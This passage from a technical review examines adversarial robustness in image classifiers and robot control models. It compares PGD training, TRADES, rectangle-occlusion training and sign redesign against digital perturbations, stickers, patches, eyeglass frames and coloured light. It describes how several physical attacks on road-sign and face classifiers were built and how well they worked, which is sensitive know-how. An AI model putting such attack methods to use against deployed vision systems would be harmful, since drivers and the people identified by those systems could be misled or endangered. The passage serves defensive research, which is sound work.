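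The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, f(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The attacker searches for the alteration that changes these probabilities most, and the weight β sets how heavily training penalises that change.

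Suppose one version of a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.95 on an unaltered image and 0.80 on the worst altered one. Its ordinary loss is 0.051 and its divergence is 0.094. A second, more cautious version gives 0.80 and 0.75, with a loss of 0.223 and a divergence of 0.007. Training minimises the loss plus β times the divergence. With β = 1 the totals are 0.145 and 0.230, so the first version has the lower total. With β = 6 they are 0.615 and 0.265, so the second does. Over a whole dataset, a high β favours models whose answers change slowly between similar images, and such models can miss the fine distinctions needed to classify some unaltered images.

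Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found the same pattern when he varied the trade-off weight in a related method. He trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with several values of the weight. For both sizes, raising the weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

Mummadi's shared training, described above, uses a weighted sum of two losses that both compare the model's answer with the correct class. The second term of TRADES instead compares the model's answers on the altered and unaltered versions of an image, so it can use unlabelled images.

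Some engineers combine two finished models without further training. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, combines an accurate classifier with a robust one and scores 95.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. A network of the same design as its robust half, also trained on 50 million generated images, scores 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. The mixture gains about 2 points of clean accuracy and loses about 1 point of robustness. That is a far better rate than the 19 to 1 of the constructed task, although p = 0.95 was an arbitrary choice there and the mixture uses more computation.

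### Are real classes far enough apart?

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap. The same list of numbers could come from either class, so some errors are unavoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether classes of real images also overlap.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured the L∞ distance from every training image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size up to r. An image from class A that is changed by at most r is still within r of class A and more than r from every other class.

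On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two such images therefore differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, while a bound of 8/255 requires only 16. Test images were at least that far from training images of other classes. Street-view house numbers came closest to the limit, with a smallest distance of 0.094 against the required 0.062, after the researchers removed three faulty examples out of 73,257. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in these datasets and attributed it to the training methods.

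Their proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but an engineer has only a sample, and two images in a finite sample nearly always differ a lot somewhere. In 50,000 inputs drawn from the constructed task, with its 10,000 weak features, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is more than 35 times the attacker's limit of 0.08. The sample would therefore pass the distance test easily, although the trade-off in that task is provably unavoidable. Yang's group acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images while their measurements cover only the collected ones. They add that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

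Their experiments on training are more persuasive. They examined PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training, a method that also learns from unlabelled images. Models trained with each method were much more accurate on the training images than on new ones, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and raised both clean and robust accuracy on new images. Since both rose together, these models had not yet reached a point where improving one requires lowering the other.

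### Extra data

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning needs more data, and Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2019 that a shortage of data can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training on a limited sample can lower that accuracy even when a single classifier would do well on both unaltered and adversarial images given unlimited data. With few images, the model can fit the region around each one in a way that makes it wrong elsewhere.

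If the loss comes from a shortage of data, as this account holds, extra images should raise clean and robust accuracy together, but if it comes from a conflict within the images themselves, as Tsipras's group argues, extra data should not remove it. The RobustBench entries below all use the WideResNet-70-16 network design on CIFAR-10.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
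| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Additional images from outside the dataset | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Accuracy rose by 8 points on unaltered images and by 13.6 points under attack. The training recipes differ in other ways, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number, since 50 million from the better generator raised both accuracies more than 100 million from an earlier one. On CIFAR-100, extra images raised the same network's accuracy from 60.86% to 69.15% on unaltered images and from 30.03% to 36.88% under attack.

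An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, who trained classifiers on growing portions of three datasets, seems to show the opposite. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as data augmentation. With more images, the benefit disappeared, and the adversarially trained models were less accurate than the ordinary ones. This is compatible with the table if ordinary training reaches its best accuracy quickly while adversarial training needs far more images to catch up. The loss of accuracy would then grow at first and shrink later, and would be near its largest at the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. The benefit for small datasets may matter for robots, which often learn from few recordings, and one defence for a robot arm raised the success rate when there was no attack.

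ImageNet offers less evidence about extra data, because most of the progress there has come with larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) credits designs such as Swin-L with strong results. One team in the list by Croce and colleagues used three networks of increasing size. The smallest scored 52.92% on unaltered images and 25.32% under attack, the middle one 64.02% and 34.96%, and the largest 68.46% and 38.14%. Both measures rose together again, but ordinary networks also improve with size, so these figures do not show whether adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less in the larger networks.

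### What recent work favours

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat the loss of accuracy as something to reduce. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives a widely accepted explanation, which is that adversarial training produces more complicated decision boundaries than ordinary training, and these generalize less well to new images. This explanation is close to the data-shortage account and fits with the robust overfitting described earlier.

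*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends closely on which features a model learns. It cites the proof by Tsipras's group and work by Ilyas and colleagues, who point to features that are useful for classifying unaltered images but sensitive to small changes. The paper also reports that methods using unlabelled data improve the trade-off, so that a model can gain on one measure without losing on the other.

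The two accounts are compatible if p can rise with more training data, as it may for photographs. In the constructed task, p is fixed at 0.95 because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. In a photograph, the robust features are whatever a network can learn that survives small changes, such as the outline of an animal or the position of its legs. These may be harder to learn than fine textures and need more images. If so, extra data in effect raises p, which loosens the cap. With p = 0.99, a clean accuracy of 99% would allow a robust accuracy of up to 99%.

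On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that most of the loss comes from too little data and imperfect methods. A fixed conflict within the images cannot easily explain how clean accuracy rose from 85% to 93% while robust accuracy also rose. Some gains did not need extra data. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who argue that adversarial training leaves a larger safety margin than it needs, reached 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy with a small network and 1 million generated images. Another team reached 83.53% and 56.66% with the same network design and number of generated images, although the teams' other training choices may differ.

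These results don't prove that the accuracy loss can reach zero. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is still slightly less accurate on unaltered images than a much smaller ordinary classifier, and the ImageNet figures don't show how much of the 12.5-point loss more data would recover. Few users have access to 300 million suitable images. Someone training a model on an ordinary budget can still realistically expect to lose several points. Work such as *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to reduce this loss.

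### Alterations that change the right answer

Both accounts assume that the original label is still correct after the image is altered. If a picture of a horse is altered until it looks like a deer but keeps the label "horse", training lowers the loss on a wrong answer.

An example with one number per image shows how this can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and class B from 12 to 22, with twice as many images in A. If the attacker can shift an image by 1, a boundary at 11 correctly classifies every image, altered or not. If the attacker can shift it by 3, a class A image at 10 can move to 13, inside class B's range, but training still labels it A. No boundary now withstands every attack, and the one with the fewest errors under attack is at 13. It protects all the A images but misclassifies the unaltered B images between 12 and 13, a tenth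 of class B.

Yang's distances do not show that a bound of 8/255 is too small for this to happen on CIFAR-10. They are distances between collected photographs, and a slightly altered picture can look like a deer to a person without matching any existing photograph of one. Some images altered within this bound do fool people, as described earlier.

These images probably explain little of the loss of clean accuracy at this bound. The CIFAR-10 models in the tables above all used essentially the same bound of 8/255, yet their clean accuracy ranges from 85.29% to 93.68%. If label-changing alterations were the main cause of the loss, extra data and larger networks would not have removed most of it.

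Perturbations from larger sets may change the correct answer, because a sticker, a shadow or a coloured lamp changes pixels by far more than 8 steps. Engineers can check whether people still recognise the altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a test in which six people viewed photographs overlaid with geometric patterns and chose the right one of ten classes more than 93% of the time, even at the strongest setting. The patterns therefore left the correct answer intact in nearly all cases. Changes of colour need the same check wherever colour is part of the answer, as when a robot has to pick up the red ball and leave the blue one.

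## Does training against small pixel changes protect against stickers?

PGD training prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, but a sticker makes large changes to a few pixels.

### How far outside the bound a sticker lies

The usual norm bound of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image change by about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 (straight-line) distance between the original and altered images is therefore at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is reached when every value changes by the full amount.

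A 7 by 7 sticker covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels, or 4.8%. It replaces 147 values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the Euclidean distance from the original image can reach √147, or 12.1. That is seven times the largest distance the bound allows. Reaching 12.1 requires an extreme contrast, such as a white sticker on a black surface. On a mid-grey surface, where each value can change by at most 0.5, a black or white sticker still moves the image by 6.1.

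Raising the bound enough to allow the sticker would not work, because a bound that lets one black pixel turn white would also let the attacker repaint the whole picture.

A larger distance does not necessarily mean more harm. In the earlier linear model, where every weight had size 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96. The sticker can lower it by at most 147 × 0.01 = 1.47, which is not much more. The two attacks differ more when the weights are unequal. The harm from small changes depends on the total size of all the weights, while the harm from a sticker depends on the total size of those under one small square. Training can shrink the overall total and still leave much of it concentrated in one small area.

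Training against small pixel changes can make a model more vulnerable to stickers than ordinary training does. This happens in a task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the one strong feature and ignores the 10,000 weak ones. Suppose a sticker covers the strong feature and 99 weak ones, and can change each by up to 2. It can always give the strong feature the wrong sign, so the adversarially trained classifier gets every example wrong. The same sticker shifts the average of the weak features by at most 0.02, half the distance from the class centre to zero, so a classifier that uses this average still gets about 98% right. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same thing happens with real images.

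### Testing the standard defences

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested the two leading defences of the time against three attacks that people had already carried out with printed objects.

- **Eyeglass frames.** The attacker fills the outline of the glasses that Sharif's team had printed with whatever pattern does most damage. The classifier told ten people apart and got 98.9% of unaltered test images right.
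- **Stop-sign stickers.** The attacker chooses the contents of the small rectangles that Eykholt's team had used. The classifier handled 16 types of American road sign, and the test set had 40 stop signs, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- **A universal patch.** The attacker designs one square patch on a handful of images, then places it at random positions on others to produce a chosen answer. The researchers tried this on both faces and signs, with patches covering from 5% to 25% of the image.

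The faces and signs came from real photographs, but software added the glasses, stickers and patches digitally. Wu and colleagues argue that their figures are therefore a lower bound on robustness to a real attack, since a real sticker must also work after printing and from different viewpoints. This is reasonable as far as the attacker's difficulties go, but a camera also adds blur and glare, which can make a classifier fail without an attack, and these tests did not include them.

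One of the two defences was PGD training, with bounds of 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training from scratch with a bound of 16 made no progress, so the team also used a curriculum that starts with a bound of 4 and doubles it in stages up to 32. The other defence, randomised smoothing, trains the classifier on images with random noise. At test time it adds fresh noise to many copies of the image (1,000 in this study) and gives the classifier's most common answer.

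Both defences did poorly against the glasses. The best PGD-trained models classified under 40% of images correctly once the attack was strong enough, and their clean accuracy was below 70%. The curriculum models kept much more clean accuracy but were far less robust. With randomised smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

For the other two attacks, the table gives the robust accuracy of the settings Wu's team selected as best for each defence. All the PGD-trained models in the table come from the curriculum, with a final bound of 16.

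| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers, 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| Patch on signs, 5% of image | 75.9% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| Patch on signs, 15% of image | 40.7% | 66.1% | 53.9% |
| Patch on faces, 5% of image | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% |
| Patch on faces, 15% of image | 19.4% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On road signs, PGD training raised accuracy on stickered stop signs from 25% to 42.5%, a difference of only seven signs in a test of 40. On faces, all eight models that Wu's group trained with PGD did worse than the undefended model against the 5% patch, scoring between 21.8% and 57.4%. The constructed task predicts this pattern, although the study did not examine which parts of the face the models relied on. Some of the eight also had low accuracy on clean images, which explains part of the drop.

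For the model in the table, the PGD training that gave this limited protection also lowered clean accuracy by 8.3 points on faces and 1.7 points on signs. With a larger bound of 32, the sign classifier misclassified more than 90% of unaltered stop signs.

Wu's group tested whether the weak results arose because resisting changes to the whole image is too hard to learn. They ran the same models against the attack used in training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a bound of 8, the curriculum model in the table scored 73.6% on faces and 86.8% on signs, while the undefended model scored 0% and 24.7%. The training had worked against small changes across the whole image, so the weak results came from the mismatch between those changes and large changes in one region.

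### Training on rectangles

The remedy keeps the min-max procedure but changes the set of perturbations it trains against. Glasses and stickers have different shapes, but both cover a limited part of the image, since covering more would look suspicious. Wu and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. They call this a rectangular occlusion attack ("occlusion" means covering). Searching every position and pattern together would take far too long, so they split the search into two parts in each training step, as follows.

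1. The program slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and records the loss at each position. It moves five pixels at a time on faces and two on signs.
2. It keeps the position with the highest loss.
3. It runs PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle only, for example with 30 steps of 8 or 50 steps of 4. Each value may move by up to 127.5, which is enough to reach any colour from mid-grey.
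4. It updates the weights on the covered image, as ordinary PGD training does.

Step 1 takes about 1,900 forward passes for a face image of 224 by 224 pixels and 256 for a road sign, before PGD begins. The researchers also tried a faster version that computes the gradient of the loss once, for the unaltered image. It adds up the squared gradients inside the rectangle at each possible position, then tests the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest totals, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. Large gradients show where small changes affect the loss most, which is only a rough guide to the effect of covering the area completely.

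The two-part search can also miss the worst rectangle, because the most damaging position for a grey rectangle may not be the most damaging one for an optimised pattern.

For faces, the team chose rectangles of 100 by 50 and 70 by 70 pixels, each covering about 10% of the image. For signs, it chose 10 by 5 and 7 by 7, each covering about 5%. On faces, the shape made little difference if PGD ran for enough steps. On signs, the square protected better against the stickers.

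### What the rectangles achieved

The model trained on 7 by 7 rectangles with the full search classified 90.5% of the stickered stop signs correctly after 1,000 attack steps. The version trained with the search that needs less computation got 84%. Both recognised every unaltered stop sign. Across all unaltered signs, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and to 95.8% with the other.

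The 90.5% is the best result from 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps, all tested on the same 40 signs. The other combinations scored between 71% and 88.5%. The average of all 16, about 81%, is a fairer estimate of what someone repeating the method could expect, and it is still well above the 62.5% for randomised smoothing.

Rectangle training also clearly beat both standard defences against the eyeglass frames, even though the frames are not rectangular. It generalised to other shapes, including a large triangle and a heart that covered 8% of the face. Clean accuracy on faces fell only slightly, from 98.9% for the undefended model to between 97.5% and 98.7%. The next table gives accuracy on faces with a universal patch, for models that used the full search and 50 PGD steps.

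| Share of image covered | Undefended | Trained on 100 × 50 | Trained on 70 × 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The protection extends beyond the 10% coverage used in training, then drops quickly as the patch grows. It may extend that far because a shared patch at a random position is a weaker attack than the training rectangles, which the program designs and places for each image. A patch designed for each face might defeat the protection at a smaller size. On road signs, accuracy fell more gradually, from 94.7% without a patch to 81.8% with 15% covered and 58.7% with 25% covered.

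Training against rectangles also gives little protection against small pixel changes. Against a 20-step PGD attack with a bound of 4, the rectangle-trained face models scored between 0.4% and 3.4%, about the same as the undefended model's 1.7%. With a bound of 2, they scored slightly lower than the undefended model. The rectangle-trained sign models scored 39% to 47% against a bound of 8, compared with 24.7% for the undefended model, but this was about half the score of the best PGD-trained model. Wu's group considered such attacks outside the scope of their defence. That is fair if the attacker can only alter the physical object, but a system whose image files are also exposed needs protection against both kinds of attack.

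### Later tests of both kinds of training

A test on a much larger set of images also found that PGD training gives only partial protection against patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten square patches, each covering about 5% of the picture, and pasted each one onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotations and shifts. Three adversarially trained networks scored 53.5–64.1% on the original photographs and 38.5–49.5% on the patched ones. Three ordinary networks went from about 70–74% to 41–54%.

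The adversarially trained networks therefore lost a smaller share of their accuracy, but because they started lower, they ended up no better than the ordinary ones. Their main advantage was that the patches almost never produced the answer the attacker wanted, doing so on at most 0.5% of images compared with up to 10.6% for the ordinary networks. That difference doesn't matter to an attacker who only needs a wrong answer. The most accurate network in the detailed comparison had trained on far more images, and it scored 83.8% on the originals and 77.4% with patches.

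Pintor's group designed the patches against three other networks and reused them on the models under test, which makes the test quick but lenient. A patch designed for the tested model would normally be more effective, so the figures of 38.5% to 49.5% probably overstate the robustness of the adversarially trained models.

Rectangle training has fared worse in later comparisons than in the original study. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline for a face classifier with 100 people. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89.4% to 80.1%. Accuracy under attack was 24.6% with stickers, 30.8% with random rectangles, 3.2% with glasses and 1.2% with a mask shaped like a respirator. Guessing would score about 1%. The undefended model scored 14.1% with the rectangles and close to zero with the other attacks, so the training helped a little, but the model was still far too weak to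 use.

Several differences might explain the gap between these results and the original ones. Wu's classifier chose among ten people instead of 100, started from a large network already trained on faces, and used images with four times as many pixels. Liu's group were also comparing the method with their own defence, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even if these differences explain the gap, the original results don't support a general claim. If the method works well only with few classes or careful tuning, its high scores on ten faces and 40 stop signs are weak evidence of how it would perform in larger systems.

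*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports similarly poor results for rectangle training, but its baseline trained against much weaker rectangles than Wu's, so the results are weak evidence about the original method. The paper tested face-matching models on computer-rendered 3D faces, with a patch covering 8% of the image. The rectangle-trained model had a clean accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 88.9% for the undefended one. Attacks to hide a person's identity succeeded in 67% to 96% of cases, and attacks to pass one person off as another succeeded in 90% to 97%. However, PGD had optimised the training rectangles for only ten steps of 2/255, which can move a colour value by at most 20 on the 255-point scale. Wu's settings allowed enough movement to turn grey into black or white.

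In both comparisons, however, rectangle training lowered clean accuracy on faces by about nine points, which contradicts the near-zero loss in the original study.

### Alternatives that hide the sticker

Liu's own method trains a second network to find the patch and cover it before the face classifier processes the image. It scored 91.4% against the glasses, compared with 3.2% for the rectangle-trained model. The score fell to 16.5% under an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence), in which the attacker optimised the glasses to fool the patch-finding network as well. Liu and colleagues then added a step that divides the image into a grid and covers whole squares, which raised the score to 82.9%.

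Such failures are common. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences for object detectors, which are models that locate objects in an image. Defences with very complex or random components held up better, partly because attackers have trouble computing useful gradients through them.

Rectangle training puts the whole defence in the network itself, so an attacker has no separate component to bypass. In Liu's tests, it scored the same under ordinary and adaptive attacks. Its results, even poor ones, are therefore less likely to be inflated by hidden gradients. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) also included the rectangular occlusion attack in its evaluation of a different defence, which must also recognise when an image belongs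 to no known class.

Wu's group left open whether anyone could prove a model robust to rectangles, rather than just fail to break it. Some later defences offer proofs for patches of limited size. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes one that covers part of the image, classifies what remains, and repeats this for every position of the cover. If the cover is sufficiently larger than the sticker, it hides the sticker completely at several positions. The attacker cannot influence the predictions there, so they should agree on the correct class, and the defence uses this agreement to detect an attack. The method gave certified protection on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of small greyscale images.

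*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists such certified defences beside rectangle training and describes one, PatchCleanser, that masks the image in two rounds. Liu's comparison also included PatchCleanser, which reached 92.7% accuracy on clean images and 63.2% with stickers, but only 5.2% with the glasses and 0.4% with the respirator mask. A proof covers only the patch sizes and shapes it assumes, and a thin frame that stretches across the whole face is hard to hide under one or two compact covers.

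Like Wu's study, all these experiments used pasted masks or computer-rendered scenes. None tested a defended model on photographs of a printed sticker, so they don't show how much of the measured protection would remain on real photographs.

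## How far does training on one kind of physical attack protect against others?

Training on images partly covered by rectangles helped some classifiers resist other objects that cover part of the image, such as eyeglass frames, but it did little against faint changes to the whole image. Physical attackers also use lamps, shadows and damage, and near a robot they can turn an object on its side, so a defender who trains against one attack needs to know how much protection carries over to the others.

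How far the protection extends depends partly on how each attack changes the pixels. An opaque sticker replaces the pixels it covers. A shadow reduces the pixel values it covers by roughly the same factor. Light added in front of the lens can only raise pixel values. Suppose a pixel on a red sign has red, green and blue values of (200, 30, 40). Ignoring the camera's own processing, a black sticker changes it to about (0, 0, 0), a shadow that halves the light changes it to (100, 15, 20), and a blue glow might change it to (200, 30, 140). A model trained only on covered rectangles has not been trained on signs that are darker or bluer all over.

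### Coloured light against a model trained on rectangles

Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, tested a light attack on such a model with a real camera. They mounted a small screen and a piece of half-reflecting glass in front of the lens, so the camera received light from both the scene and the screen. The screen showed coloured dots, which appeared blurred because the screen was so close to the lens.

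Screens and cameras both distort colours, so the team photographed 10,000 random patterns and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would appear on camera. They used the network to search for a damaging pattern for each of 17 types of road sign. For the test, they filmed model signs 3 centimetres wide from up to 47 centimetres away, equivalent to 12 metres for a full-size stop sign.

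Han's group compared the undefended classifier, which was 99% accurate without the attack, with one trained on rectangular occlusions. The table shows the share of video frames each classifier got wrong under attack at different levels of surrounding light.

| Surrounding light | Undefended | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 180 and 300 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 100% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 26.1% |
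| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 34.3% |

Han and colleagues compare 600 lux to an overcast afternoon under some cover, and 3,000 lux to noon on an overcast day. The training gave no protection in dim light, where the pattern was strongest, but a lot in brighter light. The researchers suggest that the protection is only partial because the training prepares the model for objects that hide the sign, whereas their pattern adds light without hiding anything.

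Brighter surroundings reduce the share of light that comes from the screen, so the rectangle-trained model may cope only with weak patterns. But its error rate rose again between 1,500 and 3,000 lux, which brightness alone doesn't explain. Han's group also didn't report the model's clean accuracy, so some of the errors at high brightness may be unrelated to the attack.

Rectangle training would have looked like a good defence against light if tested only in bright light, and useless if tested only in dim light. Brightness also matters for attacks that project patterns onto the object itself. According to Han and colleagues, earlier researchers showed that their attack of this kind worked only up to 120 lux. Robustness to light therefore needs a separate figure for each level of brightness.

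### Training and testing on the same attack

Results are better when the defender trains on the attack that the test will use, but many attacks still succeed. Irshad and colleagues used an image generator to imitate rust, cracks and fading on road signs, and retrained a classifier with simulated damage on half of its training images. The attacker starts from a random style of damage, draws 30 variants and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. If none fools the classifier, the attacker repeats this with stronger changes, up to 15 times.

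For robots, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, simulated three kinds of change to a tabletop scene:

- **Rotation.** The attacker turns an important object to any angle, for example so that a cup lies on its side.
- **A picture on the table.** The attacker chooses where to place an ordinary image, such as a barcode, but doesn't change the image itself.
- **A spot of light.** The attacker chooses its position, width and intensity.

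Their search samples ten settings, runs the robot with each, and moves its next samples towards the settings that did the most harm. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds and doesn't need the model's gradients. Liu's group then trained π0.5, a VLA model, on the worst cases the search found.

The table gives the share of signs misread or robot tasks failed. The robot figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

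| Attack | Under attack, before training | Under attack, after training | No attack, before | No attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sign damage | 96.2% | about 50% | 3.5% | lower than before |
| Rotated object | 85.8% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Picture on the table | 45.5% | 24.3% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Spot of light | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The light attack raised the failure rate by 8.3 points before adversarial training and by 1.3 points after it. The increase fell from 41.5 points to 19.3 for the picture and from 81.8 to 51.8 for rotation. Under rotation, the robot still failed more than half of its tasks, even though the defender had trained on the same kind of rotation.

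The result for light is encouraging but narrow. The spot had no colour setting and did little harm to the undefended model, whereas Watanabe's group, who also searched over colour, made an undefended VLA model fail every task. The two groups' models and test conditions differ, so the difference in harm may have several causes, but resistance to a plain bright spot is weak evidence of resistance to a coloured lamp. Liu's group tested their defence only in simulation, on the three kinds of change used in training. They used a real robot arm only to show that the attacks work.

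Irshad's group suggest that one reason damage is hard to train against is that it takes many forms, whereas attacks such as shadows or patches always use the same sort of pattern, which a defender can learn. They note that earlier researchers who attacked classifiers with lasers, shadows or neon light mostly used adversarial training as their standard defence. This explanation is plausible, but their classifier also had only 2,199 training images for 14 types of sign, and a larger dataset might have reduced the remaining 50%.

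The small dataset may also explain why accuracy on undamaged signs improved, just as clean accuracy improved in Tsipras's experiments with few images. Irshad and colleagues report that training on simulated damage also helps a model classify signs with real damage. This is useful to a road operator even if nobody attacks a sign, although accidental wear is an easier test than damage chosen to mislead.

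Random alterations would have been a poor substitute for the search in the robot tests. Before any defence, π0.5 failed 12% of its tasks with a randomly placed picture and 46% with a picture in a position found by the search. When Liu and colleagues spread the chosen positions ten times more widely, the failure rate on one group of tasks fell from 75% to 17%. The most harmful positions therefore occupy a small part of the table, and random placement during training would seldom reach them.

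### Patches the defender has not seen

Protection against known examples of one kind of attack can fail on new examples of the same kind. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested this on patch detectors, which decide whether an image contains an adversarial patch and leave recognition to another model. They pasted the ten patches that Pintor's group made for ImageNet photographs onto images from two datasets. Each detector passed an image through a large pretrained network and gave the resulting numbers to a simple classifier.

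When the test used the same patch as the training, the best detector was right 99.3% of the time on one dataset and 99.0% on the other. Kumar and Agarwal then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, repeating this for every patch. The best average accuracies fell to 79.9% and 76.9%, while guessing would score 50% if clean and patched images were equally common. On the first dataset, the detector with the best average scored from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

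The detectors also ranked differently on new patches. The combination that was nearly perfect on familiar patches had one of the largest drops in performance, so an engineer who chose a detector by its score on familiar patches would have picked a poor one for new attacks.

These figures are better evidence about training on a fixed stock of patches than about adversarial training in the strict sense. A detector trained on one patch can learn what that patch looks like, whereas rectangle training searches for a new pattern at every step. Vax-a-Net, a defence that Gittings and colleagues published in 2020, comes closer to this by training the classifier on patches produced by a generator network. However, the test by Kumar and Agarwal was lenient, because all ten patches came from one research team, covered the same share of the image and targeted the same three networks. A patch made by another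 method could differ more from the training patch than these ten differ from one another.

Patches can also coincide with ordinary camera noise. Kumar and Agarwal tested standard classifiers, none trained to resist patches, on a subset of ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a common network, scored 82.7% on clean images, 60.9% with patches and 12.5% with patches plus noise that turns scattered pixels black or white. ViT-B/16, a network of a different design, scored 85.1%, 82.7% and 62.8% on the same three tests. Their comparison doesn't include noise alone, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the combination. Still, a defence tested on noise-free pictures of patches may face a harder problem outdoors.

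### Changing the signs as well as the model

Road authorities decide what signs look like, so redesigning the signs is another possible defence. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) keeps the min-max objective of adversarial training but optimises the design of the signs together with the model's weights in the outer minimisation. Drivers still have to understand the signs, so the method fixes the outer shape and red border and changes only the symbol inside and its colour.

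They worked with seven types of sign and proceeded as follows.

1. For each type, they collected five alternative symbols from the internet, such as different drawings of a bicycle.
2. They trained models on each alternative, five times with different random starts, and kept the symbol that gave the highest average robust accuracy on held-out images.
3. They then adjusted the colours. At each step, the program trained the model briefly, attacked the images of one sign type, and moved that symbol's colour in the direction that lowered the loss on the attacked images.

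The colours found by the search were near the extremes of what a screen can show, such as pure red, green or blue, and they improved robustness more than the new symbols did. Random bright colours worked less well, so the search helped beyond just adding colour.

For sticker attacks, the model trained on single squares covering about 5% of the image. The test attack used four smaller stickers with about the same total area. Software placed each sticker where it did the most harm, then chose its colours. The table compares the old and new signs for two network designs.

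| Network and signs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against four stickers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original signs | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-18, redesigned signs | 97.1% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet, original signs | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| MobileNet, redesigned signs | 95.6% | 69.9% |

With the redesigned signs, ResNet-18 still misread about 16% of the stickered images, and MobileNet about 30%. Counting only signs that the model reads correctly without stickers, the redesign roughly halved the attacker's success rate, from about 30% to 14% for ResNet-18 and from about 51% to 27% for MobileNet. Clean accuracy also rose.

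People could still read the signs after they were redesigned to resist stickers. In an online study, Shua and colleagues analysed answers from 108 participants, who identified 94% of the original signs and 93% of the redesigned ones. The difference could be due to chance.

The gain may be smaller in practice. The stickers were digital, and a program made the images by pasting symbols into 14 photographed road scenes and then adding blur, noise and darkness. The study used only seven of the at least 43 types of sign in use, and good colours become harder to find as more signs have to share them. Shua's group ran the colour search ten times and reported the run that did best on validation images. They also saw large variation between runs of rectangle training on the original signs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

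The search for symbols also takes a lot of computing. Testing five alternatives for each of seven sign types, with five runs each, would take 175 runs. At the 8.2 hours that Shua's group measured for one run of rectangle training, that is about 1,430 hours on one graphics processor. A road authority would have to do this only once, and replacing the signs would cost far more than the computing.

The redesign also makes a model depend more on colour, which Shua and colleagues raise as a concern for colour-blind drivers. This may matter for attacks as well, because a coloured lamp could change the colours that distinguish the new signs. They tested stickers and small pixel changes but not attacks that use light.

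### Why wider coverage is hard

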